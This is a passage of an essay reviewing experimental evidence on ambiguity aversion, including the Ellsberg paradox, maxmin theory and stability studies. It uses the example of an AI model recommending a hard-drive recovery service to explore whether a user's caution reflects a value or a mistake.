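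Chen reports that people preferred the ambiguous bets in 14 of the 16 sessions. Across all sessions, about 78 per cent of the bets that people valued most were on a symbol. In a second experiment, 146 people each chose one bet. The unknown urn now held one ball for every other participant, marked with the symbol that person had sent, and the computer drew one ball. About 60 per cent bet on the urn rather than the coin. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), whom Chen cites, also found no ambiguity aversion when fellow participants filled the urn.

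Chen concludes that very few people, if any, are ambiguity-averse to an economically meaningful extent. But the participants had another reason to like the symbols, because they could try to guess what other people would send. In one session, 21 of 28 people sent a filled square rather than an empty one, so everyone who bet on the filled square won. People were also much more likely to bet on the symbol they had sent themselves, perhaps because they expected others to think as they did. Chen acknowledges that someone who gave their symbol a 60 per cent chance of winning could prefer it to a coin toss and still be slightly averse to ambiguity. Chen also had no comparison group with an urn filled by the experimenter, so we can't tell how much removing the experimenter's advantage mattered.

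### Aversion without an opponent

In *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, Oechssler and Roomets (2014) used a machine to create the ambiguity, so people had no opponent or anyone else to second-guess. They asked students to hammer nails into a board, and only afterwards explained that it was the back of the machine. Rubber balls dropped in at the top would bounce off the nails into black or white bags. The number of balls in each bag would decide how many blue and yellow marbles went into an urn that already held 9 green ones, for a total of 30 marbles. Neither the students nor the researchers knew how the balls would fall.

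Each student then bet once, on green or on one of the other colours, for a prize of 6 euros. Green had a known chance of 0.30. A student with no reason to think blue or yellow more common would give each a chance of 0.35, so choosing green meant giving up 5 percentage points, the same as choosing service A over B. Even so, 45.5 per cent of the 121 students chose green. Among another 53 students, who faced an ordinary urn with the same numbers, 37.7 per cent chose green.

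The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the machine should have reduced the aversion if suspicion of the researchers were the main cause. Students who thought the researchers could have manipulated the result were also not significantly more likely to choose green. Oechssler and Roomets surveyed 40 earlier experiments and found that an average of 57 per cent of subjects were ambiguity-averse, or 51 per cent in the studies that ruled out indifference. Removing the opponent therefore left most of the usual aversion in place.

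Chen objects that the instructions described the machine as meant to make the bag's contents unpredictable, which may have put students off. The students with the ordinary urn did not read that description, so the description could have hidden a fall in aversion. Repeating the experiment with neutral instructions would settle the point.

Morris could also answer that people learn the rule from dealing with other people and then apply it to machines out of habit. That is plausible, but it makes the view hard to refute. If aversion disappears when there is no opponent, the view seems right, and if it persists, Morris can attribute it to habit. A better test is whether people drop the habit once they understand that nobody can exploit them, even when keeping it is sure to leave them worse off.

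Ambiguity aversion and caution towards better-informed people can also lead to opposite choices. The economist Uzi Segal and the legal scholar Alex Stein, whom Chen discusses, argue that ambiguity-averse defendants accept harsh plea bargains because they don't know their chances at trial. But the prosecutor offering the bargain has seen many more trials than the defendant, so a defendant who distrusted offers from better-informed people would be wary of it. If Segal and Stein are right, dislike of unknown odds can outweigh distrust of the person making the offer.

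### Being judged by others

The other part of this view concerns blame. If service A fails, the user can say the odds were even and they were unlucky. If B fails, someone may ask why they trusted a firm with so little track record.

In *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986) ran five experiments to test six explanations of why people avoid ambiguous lotteries. They found support for only one, that people expect others to evaluate the decision and so pick the option that seems easiest to justify. They found no support for the idea that people suspect the ambiguous lottery is biased against them, which is the explanation closest to Morris's and Chen's.

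*Reducing ambiguity in the psychological understanding of ambiguity avoidance* (PCI RR, 2022) describes Yiu and Feldman's plan to replicate this work. PCI RR (Peer Community in Registered Reports) reviews studies before the researchers collect data, which makes it harder to fit the predictions to the results. Yiu's master's thesis, *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986* (2022), gives the results for 804 Americans recruited online.

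Participants again avoided ambiguity, although the effect was fairly small (a Cramér's V of 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1). The study found evidence that evaluation by others was one reason, with a standardised difference of 1.41 (psychologists usually call 0.8 large). But the evidence for expected regret was equally strong, at 1.43, and there was also evidence that participants suspected a biased lottery. Curley and colleagues had found no evidence for regret or suspicion.

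The large effects are less surprising given how the researchers planned to measure these reasons. In one condition, they would tell participants that the unknown bag was likely to be biased against them. Hayley Jach, who reviewed the plan, objected that this gives people information about the odds and so a good reason to avoid the bag. The researchers answered in their *Reply to decision letter #175* that the statement does not reveal the actual odds. To measure evaluation by others, they planned to ask how justifiable a choice would be, on a scale from 0 to 6. Participants could rate known odds as easier to justify and still choose the same way whether or not anyone was watching. The replication is therefore better evidence about how people see the two options than about whether an audience changes their choices.

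Blame can harm people, and an assistant should count that harm where it exists. An employee who sends the company's drive to B may lose their manager's trust if the files are gone. Nobody else will blame the same employee when the drive holds only their own photographs, so an assistant that has seen them choose cautiously at work shouldn't assume they want the same caution at home. If the assistant works for the company, the case for B is stronger, because the company wants its files back and gains little from protecting the employee's reputation.

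### When the assistant knows more than the user

Until now the assistant has known no more about the services than the user. Suppose it finds verified records of 1,000 of B's past jobs, of which 550 succeeded. Allowing for sampling error, B's success rate is probably between 0.52 and 0.58. The assistant now knows roughly what the odds are, and it can show the user the records so that they know too. Even a maxmin user who accepts this range will choose B, so the assistant no longer has to decide whether to defer to the user or correct them.

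Information doesn't always remove the conflict. If the records covered only 100 jobs, of which 55 succeeded, the plausible chance of success would still range from about 0.45 to 0.65, which is too wide to change a maxmin user's choice.

The user also has to believe the assistant, which is now the better-informed party. If it earns a commission from B, its recommendation may be no more informative than the salesperson's pitch. If it knows B's success rate and recommends B only when that rate is 0.75, a user who follows its recommendation has a 0.75 chance of success. A user who can't tell which kind of assistant they have should weigh the two possibilities. In the sales example, a 10 per cent chance that the assistant is honest is just enough to make B the better choice, because the pitch left B only slightly behind A. But a cautious user may be as unwilling to put a number on the assistant's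 honesty as on B's success rate. An assistant can make its honesty easier to judge by disclosing any payments and linking to records that the user can check independently.

Sellers may also try to exploit the assistant. If it always books the service with the highest estimated success rate, a bad firm can plant favourable reports to raise its own estimate. The assistant then needs some of the caution it might have corrected in the user. Before relying on the figure of 0.55, it should find out who wrote the reports on B and whether those people gain from the booking.

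An assistant that followed this view would choose A when the only evidence for B came from people selling it, and would choose B when independent evidence favoured it and the user had nobody to answer to. If the user still wanted A in the second case, the assistant would explain why their usual caution was unnecessary there.

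## Does the aversion survive explanation?

When an assistant explains why B is the better choice, the user may switch, or may understand every step and still want A. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would call a preference rational if the person, after reconsidering it, is not ashamed of it and does not want to revise it. Siniscalchi accepts this test, and Ellsberg had already used a similar one in his doctoral thesis.

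Experiments can therefore test part of the philosophical dispute. If people abandon Ellsberg's choices once they understand them, both sides should call the choices mistakes. If people keep them, Al-Najjar and Weinstein lose their main argument, though a strict follower of Savage could still say that these people are wrong.

Siniscalchi also sets two minimum requirements for rational preferences, which hold even if a person would reject them on reflection. The preferences must be transitive (someone who prefers f to g and g to h must prefer f to h), and they must not lead a person to choose an option that is worse than another whatever happens. In several experiments, people have chosen such options.

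### Teaching the arithmetic

In *Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion*, Jia, Furlong and colleagues (2020) taught people about the paradox directly. They recruited 127 adults around Yale University and analysed the choices of 119. Each person chose 180 times between a 50 per cent chance of 5 dollars and another lottery, usually with a bigger prize. In the ambiguous lotteries, the subject would draw from a bag of red and blue chips whose proportions were partly hidden. For example, red might make up anything from 25 to 75 per cent of the chips.

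Red won in half of the trials with each bag and blue in the other half, and the researchers paid out on one trial picked at random. Like Raiffa's coin, the random pick gave every ambiguous lottery an exact 50 per cent chance of winning. Subjects who understood this would always take the ambiguous lottery when its prize was above 5 dollars, but on average subjects took it 70 per cent of the time.

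One group then worked through the calculation, a second watched it, and a third learned about an unrelated statistical mistake. Everyone then made another 180 choices. The table also shows how often people took lotteries with a known but lower chance of a bigger prize, which the lesson did not cover.

| Lesson | People | Ambiguous lottery, before | Ambiguous lottery, after | Risky lottery, before | Risky lottery, after |
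|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the calculation | 40 | 70% | 85% | 53% | 59% |
| Watched the calculation | 40 | 70% | 82% | 51% | 57% |
| Unrelated lesson | 39 | 69% | 66% | 55% | 54% |

A short lesson removed a little under half of the costly choices, but it is not clear that people changed because they had understood it. The researchers asked them to explain the paradox in writing and marked the answers out of 3. The two groups that had the lesson averaged only 1.3 and 1.5, and people with higher marks had not changed their choices any more than the others. The lesson also ended by pointing out that subjects would do best always to take the ambiguous lottery with the larger prize. Jia and colleagues could not rule out that some subjects simply did what the experimenter seemed to want. The rise in risky choices is consistent with this, since people may have taken the lesson as general advice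 to be bolder, although the researchers suggest that it may instead have made people think harder about probabilities.

The aversion that remained is just as hard to interpret. Some people may have valued known odds for their own sake, but marks were so low that many had probably not fully understood the lesson. Others may have judged each trial as if it were the only one, in which case the random payment offers no hedge.

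Someone who fully understood the lesson could have remained averse to ambiguity, because the lesson showed that a hedge made these particular lotteries unambiguous. The hard-drive user has no such hedge and so cannot conclude that service B is unambiguous.

### Hearing both sides

A fairer test also presents the case for preferring known odds. In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people written arguments for and against the choices that Allais and Ellsberg had described. The arguments were about the independence axiom, a close relative of Savage's sure-thing principle, and many people still violated the axiom after reading the case for it.

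In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) based their arguments on Raiffa's coin. They showed students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, a box with 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and a second box with 100 balls, each green or yellow, in unknown proportions. A student could bet on white, green or yellow to win 10 dollars. Nobody who assigns a single probability to each colour should bet on white, because at least one of green and yellow must have a chance of 50 per cent or more.

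Some students had a fourth option, in which a coin toss after the draw would decide whether their bet was on green or yellow. This gave them an exact 50 per cent chance of winning. The other students did not have this option, but those who saw videos heard that they could toss a coin in their heads.

One video gave Raiffa's argument for the coin, and the other gave the standard reply, that once the coin has landed the student is left with a bet with unknown odds. Neither video recommended a bet, and a third party read the scripts so that students would not hear them as the experimenters' advice. The table shows how many students bet on white.

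| Videos | Without a coin option | With a coin option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% |
| For the coin | 27% | 29% |
| Against the coin | – | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% |

Most students who had heard both sides chose white, the bet with known odds, when there was no real coin, but 55 per cent let a coin choose between green and yellow when there was one. A maxmin chooser, who judges each option by its worst case, would do the same. If winning is worth 100 and any mixture of green and yellow is possible, the worst-case value is 50 for the coin, 49 for white, and 0 for green or yellow alone. Savage's theory rules out choosing white, with or without the coin. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that theories of ambiguity aversion have a broader appeal on reflection than Savage's theory.

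If the choices people made after both videos reflect their considered judgment, the 23 per cent who bet on white when a coin was available were making a mistake according to either kind of theory. Up to another 35 per cent were ambiguity-averse in the way theories of ambiguity aversion describe, and the remaining 42 per cent or so chose as Savage's theory prescribes.

These proportions are rough. Each of the 364 students chose only once, so the experiment compares different people and can't show whether anyone changed their mind. The rise from 45 to 58 per cent could be chance (p = 0.14), and the fall from 37 to 23 per cent is borderline (p = 0.057). The gap between 58 and 23 per cent is much too large to be chance, but the researchers thought of testing it only after seeing the data. Among students without a coin option, 17 per cent said the videos had made their preferences less clear,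 compared with 3 per cent of those with one. Students who bet on white also gave up only one percentage point, while the hard-drive user gives up an estimated five by choosing A.

Talking a decision over with other people is another kind of reflection, and it does seem to reduce ambiguity aversion. Kuzmics and colleagues cite four studies in which people decided in groups or while others watched. On the whole, these studies found choices closer to ambiguity-neutral. But people in a group may be giving in to each other as well as learning.

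### Choices that the theories of ambiguity cannot explain

*An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022) reports a companion experiment in which the coin was an implicit part of the bet. Twenty-seven students at Washington University in St. Louis bet on the same two boxes, but they would first see two balls drawn from the green-and-yellow box, each put back afterwards. Before the draws, they had to say how they would bet after each possible result: two greens, two yellows, green then yellow, or yellow then green.

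Let g be the fraction of green balls. The chance of drawing green then yellow is g(1 − g), and the chance of yellow then green is (1 − g)g, so the two orders are equally likely whatever the mixture. Someone who plans to follow two different balls with a bet on whichever colour was drawn first therefore has the equivalent of Raiffa's coin, and exactly a 50 per cent chance of winning when the balls differ.

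Betting on white after both orders gives only a 0.49 chance of winning. It is the worse plan for every mixture that contains both colours, so maxmin and the other standard theories of ambiguity aversion rule it out. Yet 17 of the 27 students chose it, and one more chose another plan that the theories rule out. When the researchers asked the 17 what they would have done without the two extra draws, 15 said they would have bet on white.

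This suggests that the theories are wrong about many of the people who make Ellsberg's choice. These people may be following a simpler rule, such as "take the bet whose odds I know". The result does not show that they would defend the rule, because nobody told them that the order of the balls could serve as a coin. When the coin was an explicit option in Santa Barbara and students had seen both videos, only 23 per cent still made the choice that the theories cannot explain. The St. Louis sample is also so small that the true share of people who would choose such plans could be anywhere from 46 to 83 per cent.

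Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, found similar behaviour in a much larger sample, 708 Americans recruited online to match the population in age and gender. One urn held 50 red and 50 blue balls, and the other held red and blue in an unknown mixture. In the main bets, people would draw two balls from one of the urns, putting the first back before drawing the second, and win 3 dollars if the colours matched. If p is the fraction of red balls, the chance of a match is

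p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)²

When two balls are drawn with replacement from an urn containing at most two colours, the chance that they match is never below ½, so not knowing the mixture can't make a bet on a match worse than it would be with an even split. The chance is 0.52 if 60 of the 100 balls are red, and 1 if all the balls are the same colour.

The researchers asked people how much money each bet was worth to them. They also included ordinary bets, in which people picked a colour and drew one ball.

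| Bet | Chance of winning | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| One ball, known urn | 50% | $1.18 |
| Two balls, known urn | 50% | $1.10 |
| One ball, unknown urn | Unknown | $1.06 |
| Two balls, unknown urn | At least 50% | $1.01 |

Jabarian and Lazarus report that 55 per cent of people valued the best bet below the one-ball bet on the known urn. The best bet had unknown odds and also needed a second ball, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unknown odds. When both bets involved two balls, 44.6 per cent preferred the known urn.

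The researchers believe that these people dislike ambiguity itself, not only the bad outcomes it might bring. Their evidence is that people seemed to understand two-ball bets. A group of 179 people valued an urn with 40 to 60 red balls at $0.99, one with 60 to 100 at $1.32 and one with 95 to 100 at $2.08, so they could see that a lopsided urn is better. Half of this group valued the lopsided urns first, but the group as a whole still marked down the unknown urn as much as everyone else did.

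This is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. People can see that two balls from a nearly all-red urn will probably match without realising that any uneven mixture makes a match more likely than an even one does. The same group valued the completely unknown urn at 97 cents, about the same as the urn with 40 to 60 red balls, although the unknown urn could be far more lopsided. The test for learning also included the half who saw the lopsided urns last and had no chance to learn from them, which would hide part of any effect.

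A misunderstanding could explain the whole result. If people imagine that the two balls come from separately filled urns, one 80 per cent red and the other 20 per cent red, the chance of a match would be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and they would have good reason to avoid the bet. Jabarian and Lazarus could not rule this out, because people valued a bet that did use two separate urns about the same as the bet on a single unknown urn.

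In an earlier version of the paper, Jabarian and Lazarus (2022) propose a cleaner test. People would choose between an urn in which half the balls are red and one in which at least half are red, and would win by drawing red. The researchers expect most people to choose the second urn, because the wording makes its advantage obvious. They accept that a critic could then attribute the two-ball result to muddled calculation.

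An assistant could similarly ask the hard-drive user whether they would still choose A if B were certain to work at least half the time, but nobody knew how much more often. A maxmin user would say no. A user who said yes might be confused, or might object to unknown odds even when they can only help. By Siniscalchi's minimum standard, that preference is irrational if the user only wants the files. If the user also cares about knowing the odds, B is not better in every respect, so the preference is not irrational by that standard.

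### Ambiguity or complexity?

People may also avoid unknown odds because bets that involve them are hard to think about. Yoram Halevy reported in 2007 that people who avoid ambiguity also tend to mishandle compound lotteries, in which one chance event sets the odds of another. For example, a deck might be equally likely to be 25 or 75 per cent red. A bet on red then has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and someone who would pay to swap it for an ordinary 50 per cent bet has arguably made an arithmetic mistake. If ambiguity aversion is the same mistake, people who are good at probability should not have it.

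In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti tested this on 84 professionals at an international congress of actuaries and 125 students at Bocconi University in Milan. Most of the actuaries had a master's degree or a doctorate, and they averaged 13 years of relevant work experience. The researchers measured how much of a bet's value people would give up to bet on an ordinary 50-50 deck instead.

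| Deck to avoid | Actuaries | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of 25% or 75% red | 2% | 14% |
| Unknown mixture of red and black | 19% | 19% |

The actuaries had almost no trouble with the compound lottery but disliked the unknown deck as much as the students did. A dislike of complexity helped predict how ambiguity-averse a person was among the students, but not among the actuaries. Poor arithmetic may therefore explain part of the aversion in ordinary people, but it cannot explain all of it.

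Actuaries' choices are imperfect evidence of what other people would want on reflection. They may have brought a professional habit to the experiment, since insurers often deal with customers who know more about their own risks than the insurers do. Aydogan and colleagues also did not show them the arguments for and against ambiguity aversion, so the actuaries' training is only a proxy for reflection.

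Another approach is to sort people by how well they understand the task. For *You Need to Recognise Ambiguity to Avoid It*, Chew, Ratchford and Sagi (2018) disguised Ellsberg's two-urn problem in a more complicated form. People who did badly on comprehension questions seemed to choose at random, while those who did well avoided the ambiguous bet about as often as people do in the simple version. The researchers also sorted people by whether they would assign a probability to a draw from a deck of unknown composition.

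RealKM's summary of the work, *The Ellsberg Paradox and the ambiguity and complexity of decision-making*, reports that 69 per cent of the people who understood the task well preferred not to name a probability. Of these, 84 per cent were ambiguity-averse, compared with only 31 per cent of those who did name one. To the researchers' surprise, the people who declined to name a probability tended to be more reflective, more analytic and better educated.

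The gap between 84 and 31 per cent is weak evidence, because refusing to name a probability and refusing to bet on one may reflect the same attitude. The finding about reflective people is more informative, because if ambiguity aversion were only a failure to think, it should be rarest among those who think most. But this experiment too recorded what thoughtful people chose without showing them the arguments against their choices.

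### What persistence and change can show

Ambiguity aversion could persist as a feeling after people have stopped believing in it, just as someone who has measured the two lines in an optical illusion still sees one as longer. That person doesn't value unequal lines, since they would trust the ruler if they had to cut a plank. To tell whether a persistent aversion is a value or only a feeling of this kind, an experimenter has to ask people whether they stand by their choice or by the argument against it.

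In a 2022 study of choices with known odds, as Kuzmics and colleagues describe it, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people whether they wanted their choices to satisfy various axioms, then had them choose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke an axiom they had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider. In 47 per cent of cases people changed their choices to fit the axiom, and in 13 per cent they withdrew their support for the axiom. In the other 40 per cent they did neither.

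This design reduces the problem of deference, because telling people that two of their answers conflict does not tell them which one to change. Its results support the error view for many violations of expected utility, but they do not carry over directly to Ellsberg's. An axiom about known odds may be easier to accept than the sure-thing principle, which requires people to ignore the feature that attracts them to the known urn. The 40 per cent who resolved nothing also show that reflection does not always produce an answer.

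The outcome also depends on which explanations people hear. In the Santa Barbara experiment, 27 per cent of students without a coin option bet on white after the video in favour of the coin, compared with 58 per cent after both videos. An assistant could therefore truthfully report that most of its users accepted Savage's view if it gave them only the argument for the coin, or that most did not if it gave them both arguments. Users may also agree with an assistant more readily than subjects agree with an experimenter, since they have already asked it for help.

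The assistant should therefore present both cases to the hard-drive user before recommending anything, and then describe the conflict without saying how to resolve it. The user wants the best chance of recovering the files and thinks B offers it, but has chosen A. One of these has to change, unless the user wants something besides the files. If the user switches to B, they have treated choosing A as a mistake. If they decide that 0.55 was never really their estimate, they have a reason for choosing A that Savage would accept. If they say they also care about knowing the odds, that is a value the assistant should respect.

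## Is the attitude stable enough to be learned?

An assistant cannot go through the arguments for and against ambiguity aversion with the user before every booking, so it will mostly have to rely on past choices. These help only if the user's attitude to ambiguity is the same the next time they choose. A user's choices might be inconsistent even within one sitting. Their attitude might also change over months, differ between buying shares and choosing a repair shop, or depend on the wording of the question.

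### Fifty choices in one sitting

Dembo and colleagues studied whether people's choices were consistent with one another, using data that David Ahn and colleagues had published in 2014. Each of 154 people divided a budget among three assets 50 times, at prices that changed every round. Each asset paid out only if its own state of the world occurred. Subjects knew that one asset had a one-third chance of paying out, but not how the remaining two-thirds was split between the other two. Anyone who disliked ambiguity could buy equal amounts of those two and receive the same payment whichever one paid out.

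The researchers first measured how close each person came to having consistent preferences of any kind. Suppose someone buys bundle X when Y would have cost 95 per cent of the budget, and in another round buys Y when X would have cost 90 per cent. These choices conflict because each time the person turned down a cheaper bundle that they chose in the other round. The conflict disappears if we count only alternatives that cost less than 95 per cent of the budget. This person therefore scores 0.95, which means their inconsistency may have wasted up to 5 per cent of their money.

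Only 20 of the 154 people were perfectly consistent, but the group's median consistency score was about 0.96. The median was about 0.97 among 168 other people who did the same task with all three chances known. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, so not knowing the chances does not seem to make people choose more erratically.

Stricter versions of the score require the preferences to fit a particular theory. The table shows how many people passed each threshold.

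| What the choices have to fit | Score above 0.85 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with equal probabilities | 54% | 29% | 14% |
| Any single-probability model, with equal probabilities | 66% | 45% | 22% |
| Alpha-maxmin | 71% | 40% | 16% |
| Any model that allows a set of priors | 83% | 68% | 38% |

Different theories fit different people. Alpha-maxmin fitted 43 per cent of subjects better than the single-probability models did, the reverse was true for 45 per cent, and the remaining 12 per cent were ties. One subject, who almost always bought equal amounts of the two ambiguous assets, scored 0.66 under expected utility and 0.85 under alpha-maxmin. However, not all of the 43 per cent are ambiguity-averse, since alpha-maxmin also describes people who like ambiguity.

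A more flexible theory will always fit at least as well, so Dembo and colleagues compared the subjects with simulated people who chose partly at random. Allowing a set of priors improved the fit more for the real people than for the simulated ones. For 80 subjects, a set of priors explained more of the departure from expected utility than it left unexplained, and for 74 it explained less. When the researchers repeated this part of the analysis on random halves of each person's choices, all but 14 people fell reliably into one group or the other. So the pattern doesn't depend on a few odd choices, though a mood that lasted the whole session would produce the same result.

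On average, the best-fitting α was just above one half, and nearly everyone's was below 0.65. When several values fitted a person equally well, the researchers took the one closest to one half, which may make people look more neutral than they are.

An aversion that mild would not change the hard-drive booking. At an α of 0.55, with the full range of success rates, service B is worth 53 to the user and A is worth 50, so both a deferring and a correcting assistant would pick B.

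This is only an illustration, because we cannot infer α and the set of priors separately from choices. In the experiment, an α of 0.55 with every split of the two-thirds treated as possible produces exactly the same choices as maxmin with each ambiguous asset's chance limited to between 0.30 and 0.37. A maxmin chooser who took B's range at face value would choose A.

### Months and years later

*Intertemporal stability of ambiguity preferences* (Duersch, Römer and Roth, 2013) tested whether people keep the same attitude to ambiguity over time. In Heidelberg, 110 people, nearly all students, chose between bets on Ellsberg's three-colour urn in November, and 105 came back in January. The study used each pair of bets to classify a person as averse to ambiguity, neutral or attracted to it. A separate group made all its choices in one session.

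| Time between choices | Same attitude both times |
|---|---|
| None (same answer sheet) | 79% |
| About ten minutes | 71% |
| About two months | 57% |
| Random answers | 37.5% |

The later published version, *Intertemporal stability of uncertainty preferences* (Duersch, Römer and Roth, 2017), gives the figure for back-to-back choices as 75 per cent.

Random answers are an easy standard to beat. About 54 per cent of all the choices were averse, 37 per cent neutral and 10 per cent ambiguity-seeking. If people had no attitude of their own and chose at random in those proportions, two choices would match about 44 per cent of the time. The 57 per cent that matched after two months is only about a quarter of the way from 44 per cent to perfect agreement.

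Subjects who correctly recalled their November choices were about as consistent after two months as after ten minutes, while the choices of those who had forgotten were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. People may repeat a choice they remember to seem consistent or to avoid thinking again. Or they may follow a simple rule, such as taking the known odds, and work out their earlier choice from it. An assistant that shows users their booking history could make their attitudes look more settled than they are.

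A much larger study, *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2025), surveyed 2,177 ordinary Dutch people in up to six waves over two and a half years. Participants chose between winning 20 euros if, for example, the Amsterdam stock index rose by more than 10% in six months, and winning 20 euros with a known chance. The researchers varied the known chance and found the point at which each person was roughly indifferent between the two.

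For an ambiguity-neutral person, the matching chances for an event and its opposite add up to 1. Here the averages for that rise and its opposite were 0.36 and 0.52, which add up to 0.88. The researchers summarised each person with a score for aversion, a score for insensitivity (how little their choices respond when an event becomes more likely) and a measure of random error. In their model, an event that someone thinks has probability p is as attractive as a known chance of

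m = p − a + s(½ − p)

where a is aversion and s is insensitivity. The formula applies to events that the person considers neither impossible nor certain.

The table shows how well people's scores predicted their later scores and how well their stock-market scores predicted their scores for bets on the Dutch winter climate. A slope of 1 would mean differences between people carried over completely. The brackets give approximate 95 per cent intervals.

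| Comparison | Aversion, raw | Aversion, corrected for error | Insensitivity, raw | Insensitivity, corrected for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three waves with last three | 0.25 (0.23 to 0.27) | 0.95 (0.81 to 1.09) | 0.36 (0.34 to 0.38) | 0.97 (0.89 to 1.05) |
| Stock market with climate | 0.69 (0.63 to 0.75) | 1.04 (0.94 to 1.14) | 0.35 (0.31 to 0.39) | 0.60 (0.52 to 0.68) |

The raw and corrected figures over time differ so much because a single survey measures the attitude badly. The correction assumes that errors in separate surveys are unrelated, so anything two surveys have in common comes from something lasting. A corrected slope close to 1 means that an early and a late survey have about as much in common as two early ones. People therefore have a lasting attitude that hardly fades over the period, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the differences between people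 in a single survey. The correction treats the rest as error, including moods and opinions that people sincerely held at the time.

That is discouraging for an assistant with a short record to learn from. Each survey involved 21 to 28 choices. By the usual formula for averaging noisy measurements, if each person's results were averaged over six surveys, or well over a hundred choices, lasting attitudes would account for about two-thirds of the differences between people. Few users will give an assistant that many clean comparisons between known and unknown odds.

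Attitudes to known risks are not obviously more stable than attitudes to ambiguity. Von Gaudecker and colleagues cite a review of large studies that found correlations between 0.13 and 0.48 when people's risk aversion was measured again after at least a month. The 0.25 for ambiguity aversion is inside that range. Duersch and colleagues found that 85 per cent of their subjects made similar choices about known risks after two months, compared with 57 per cent for ambiguity, but the two figures come from different tests. Subjects counted as consistent about risk if their answer moved by no more than one row in a list of ten, and as consistent about ambiguity if they landed in the same one of three categories. If an adviser can learn a client's attitude to risk, stability alone gives little reason to think that ambiguity is different.

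### What the Dutch results imply for service B

Von Gaudecker and colleagues sorted people into four types. We can apply their estimates to the hard-drive user if we assume that the user thinks about recovery services the way these people think about the stock market. To get the last two columns below, we put B's 0.55 into the formula with each type's average scores and random error.

| Type | Share of people | Known chance as attractive as B | How often they would choose B over A |
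|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly neutral | 30% | 0.54 | 60% |
| Ambiguity-averse | 27% | 0.36 | 17% |
| Ambiguity-seeking | 23% | 0.57 | 68% |
| Very noisy | 20% | 0.49 | 48% |

Only the averse type has a strong preference between the services. The noisy type chooses almost at random, and von Gaudecker and colleagues say that these choices reveal little about attitudes. People of the noisy type were also the oldest on average and had the most trouble with numbers. An assistant that treated a run of their cautious choices as a value would be mistaking chance for preference.

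Someone with the median scores from a single survey (0.028 for aversion and 0.6 for insensitivity) would find B as attractive as a known chance of 0.492, and so would narrowly choose A. The typical subject in the portfolio experiment, however, seemed to prefer B. The average attitude is too close to the line between preferring A and preferring B to be a good default for users the assistant does not know.

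The types, measured with bets for 20 euros, also predict what people do with their own money. The averse type was 23 percentage points less likely than the nearly neutral type to own risky assets such as shares. Controlling for wealth, education, risk aversion, skill with numbers and other characteristics reduced the gap to 8 points. This doesn't show whether the people without shares are getting what they want or making a costly mistake. Evidence of this kind is scarcer for patients. Economists have modelled how unknown odds might affect treatment choices, but they assumed ambiguity aversion in those models instead of measuring it.

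### From the stock market to other decisions

The comparison with climate suggests that aversion carries over from one source of uncertainty to another, while insensitivity carries over less well. Von Gaudecker and colleagues conclude that aversion is a preference that persists across situations, and that how ambiguous each situation seems to people varies. Similarly, *Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments* reports that, in a representative sample of investors, aversion was highly correlated across a familiar company's shares, a local stock index, a foreign one and a cryptocurrency.

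So an assistant that has watched a user invest may have some evidence of how they would choose a recovery service, but it would need new evidence of how uncertain that service seems to them. Even the first inference may not hold, because the Dutch survey changed what people were betting on but kept the prize at 20 euros, so it did not test whether someone who is cautious about money is equally cautious about family photographs.

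### Long shots and losses

Most researchers who followed Ellsberg studied bets with a moderate chance of winning. Ambiguity aversion often weakens or reverses when that chance is small or when people stand to lose. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, tested this with more than 500 people, each of whom faced only one kind of bet. The bag of unknown contents held chips of up to two colours when the chance was moderate and up to ten when it was low. People picked their own colour beforehand, so the experimenters could not rig the bag against them. Those who faced losses could lose 20 euros that the experimenters had given them.

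The table compares the results with the pattern the researchers expected based on Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen's survey of earlier work.

| Bet | Expected from earlier studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, chance of about ½ | Averse | Averse |
| Gain, chance of about 1/10 | Seeking | Neutral or seeking |
| Loss, chance of about ½ | Seeking | Neutral or seeking |
| Loss, chance of about 1/10 | Averse | Neutral or seeking |

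The later version, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2018), reaches the same conclusion. Results for unlikely losses are less settled. *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015) used stock indices instead of bags and found the full pattern in the middle column, including aversion to ambiguity about unlikely losses. For more likely losses, *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency* notes that only a minority of studies find aversion.

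Insensitivity can explain the reversal for gains. With the median Dutch scores, an event with a probability of 0.25 is as attractive as a known chance of 0.37, and one with a probability of 0.75 is only as attractive as a known chance of 0.57. The same person therefore avoids unknown odds when success is likely and seeks them when it is unlikely. If the user's next drive is so badly burnt that the established service recovers only a quarter of such cases, the user might prefer a new service whose estimated chance is also 0.25. An assistant that had learned "avoid new firms" from easier jobs would then choose wrongly.

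The difference between gains and losses also affects how an assistant should word its questions. Users can see the same booking as a possible gain or a possible loss, so an assistant that asks only about recovering files, never about losing them, may record caution that its own wording helped produce.

### Ellsberg's two experiments disagree

Even the layout of the urns affects how averse to ambiguity people appear. In *Ellsberg's Hidden Paradox*, Crockett, Izhakian and Jamison compared Ellsberg's two-urn, two-colour experiment with his single urn of three colours. Under both layouts people were averse to ambiguity for likely gains and slightly attracted to it for unlikely ones, but both attitudes were much weaker with three colours. Duersch and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by Dale Stahl, which found 70 per cent of people averse with two colours and 55 per cent with three.

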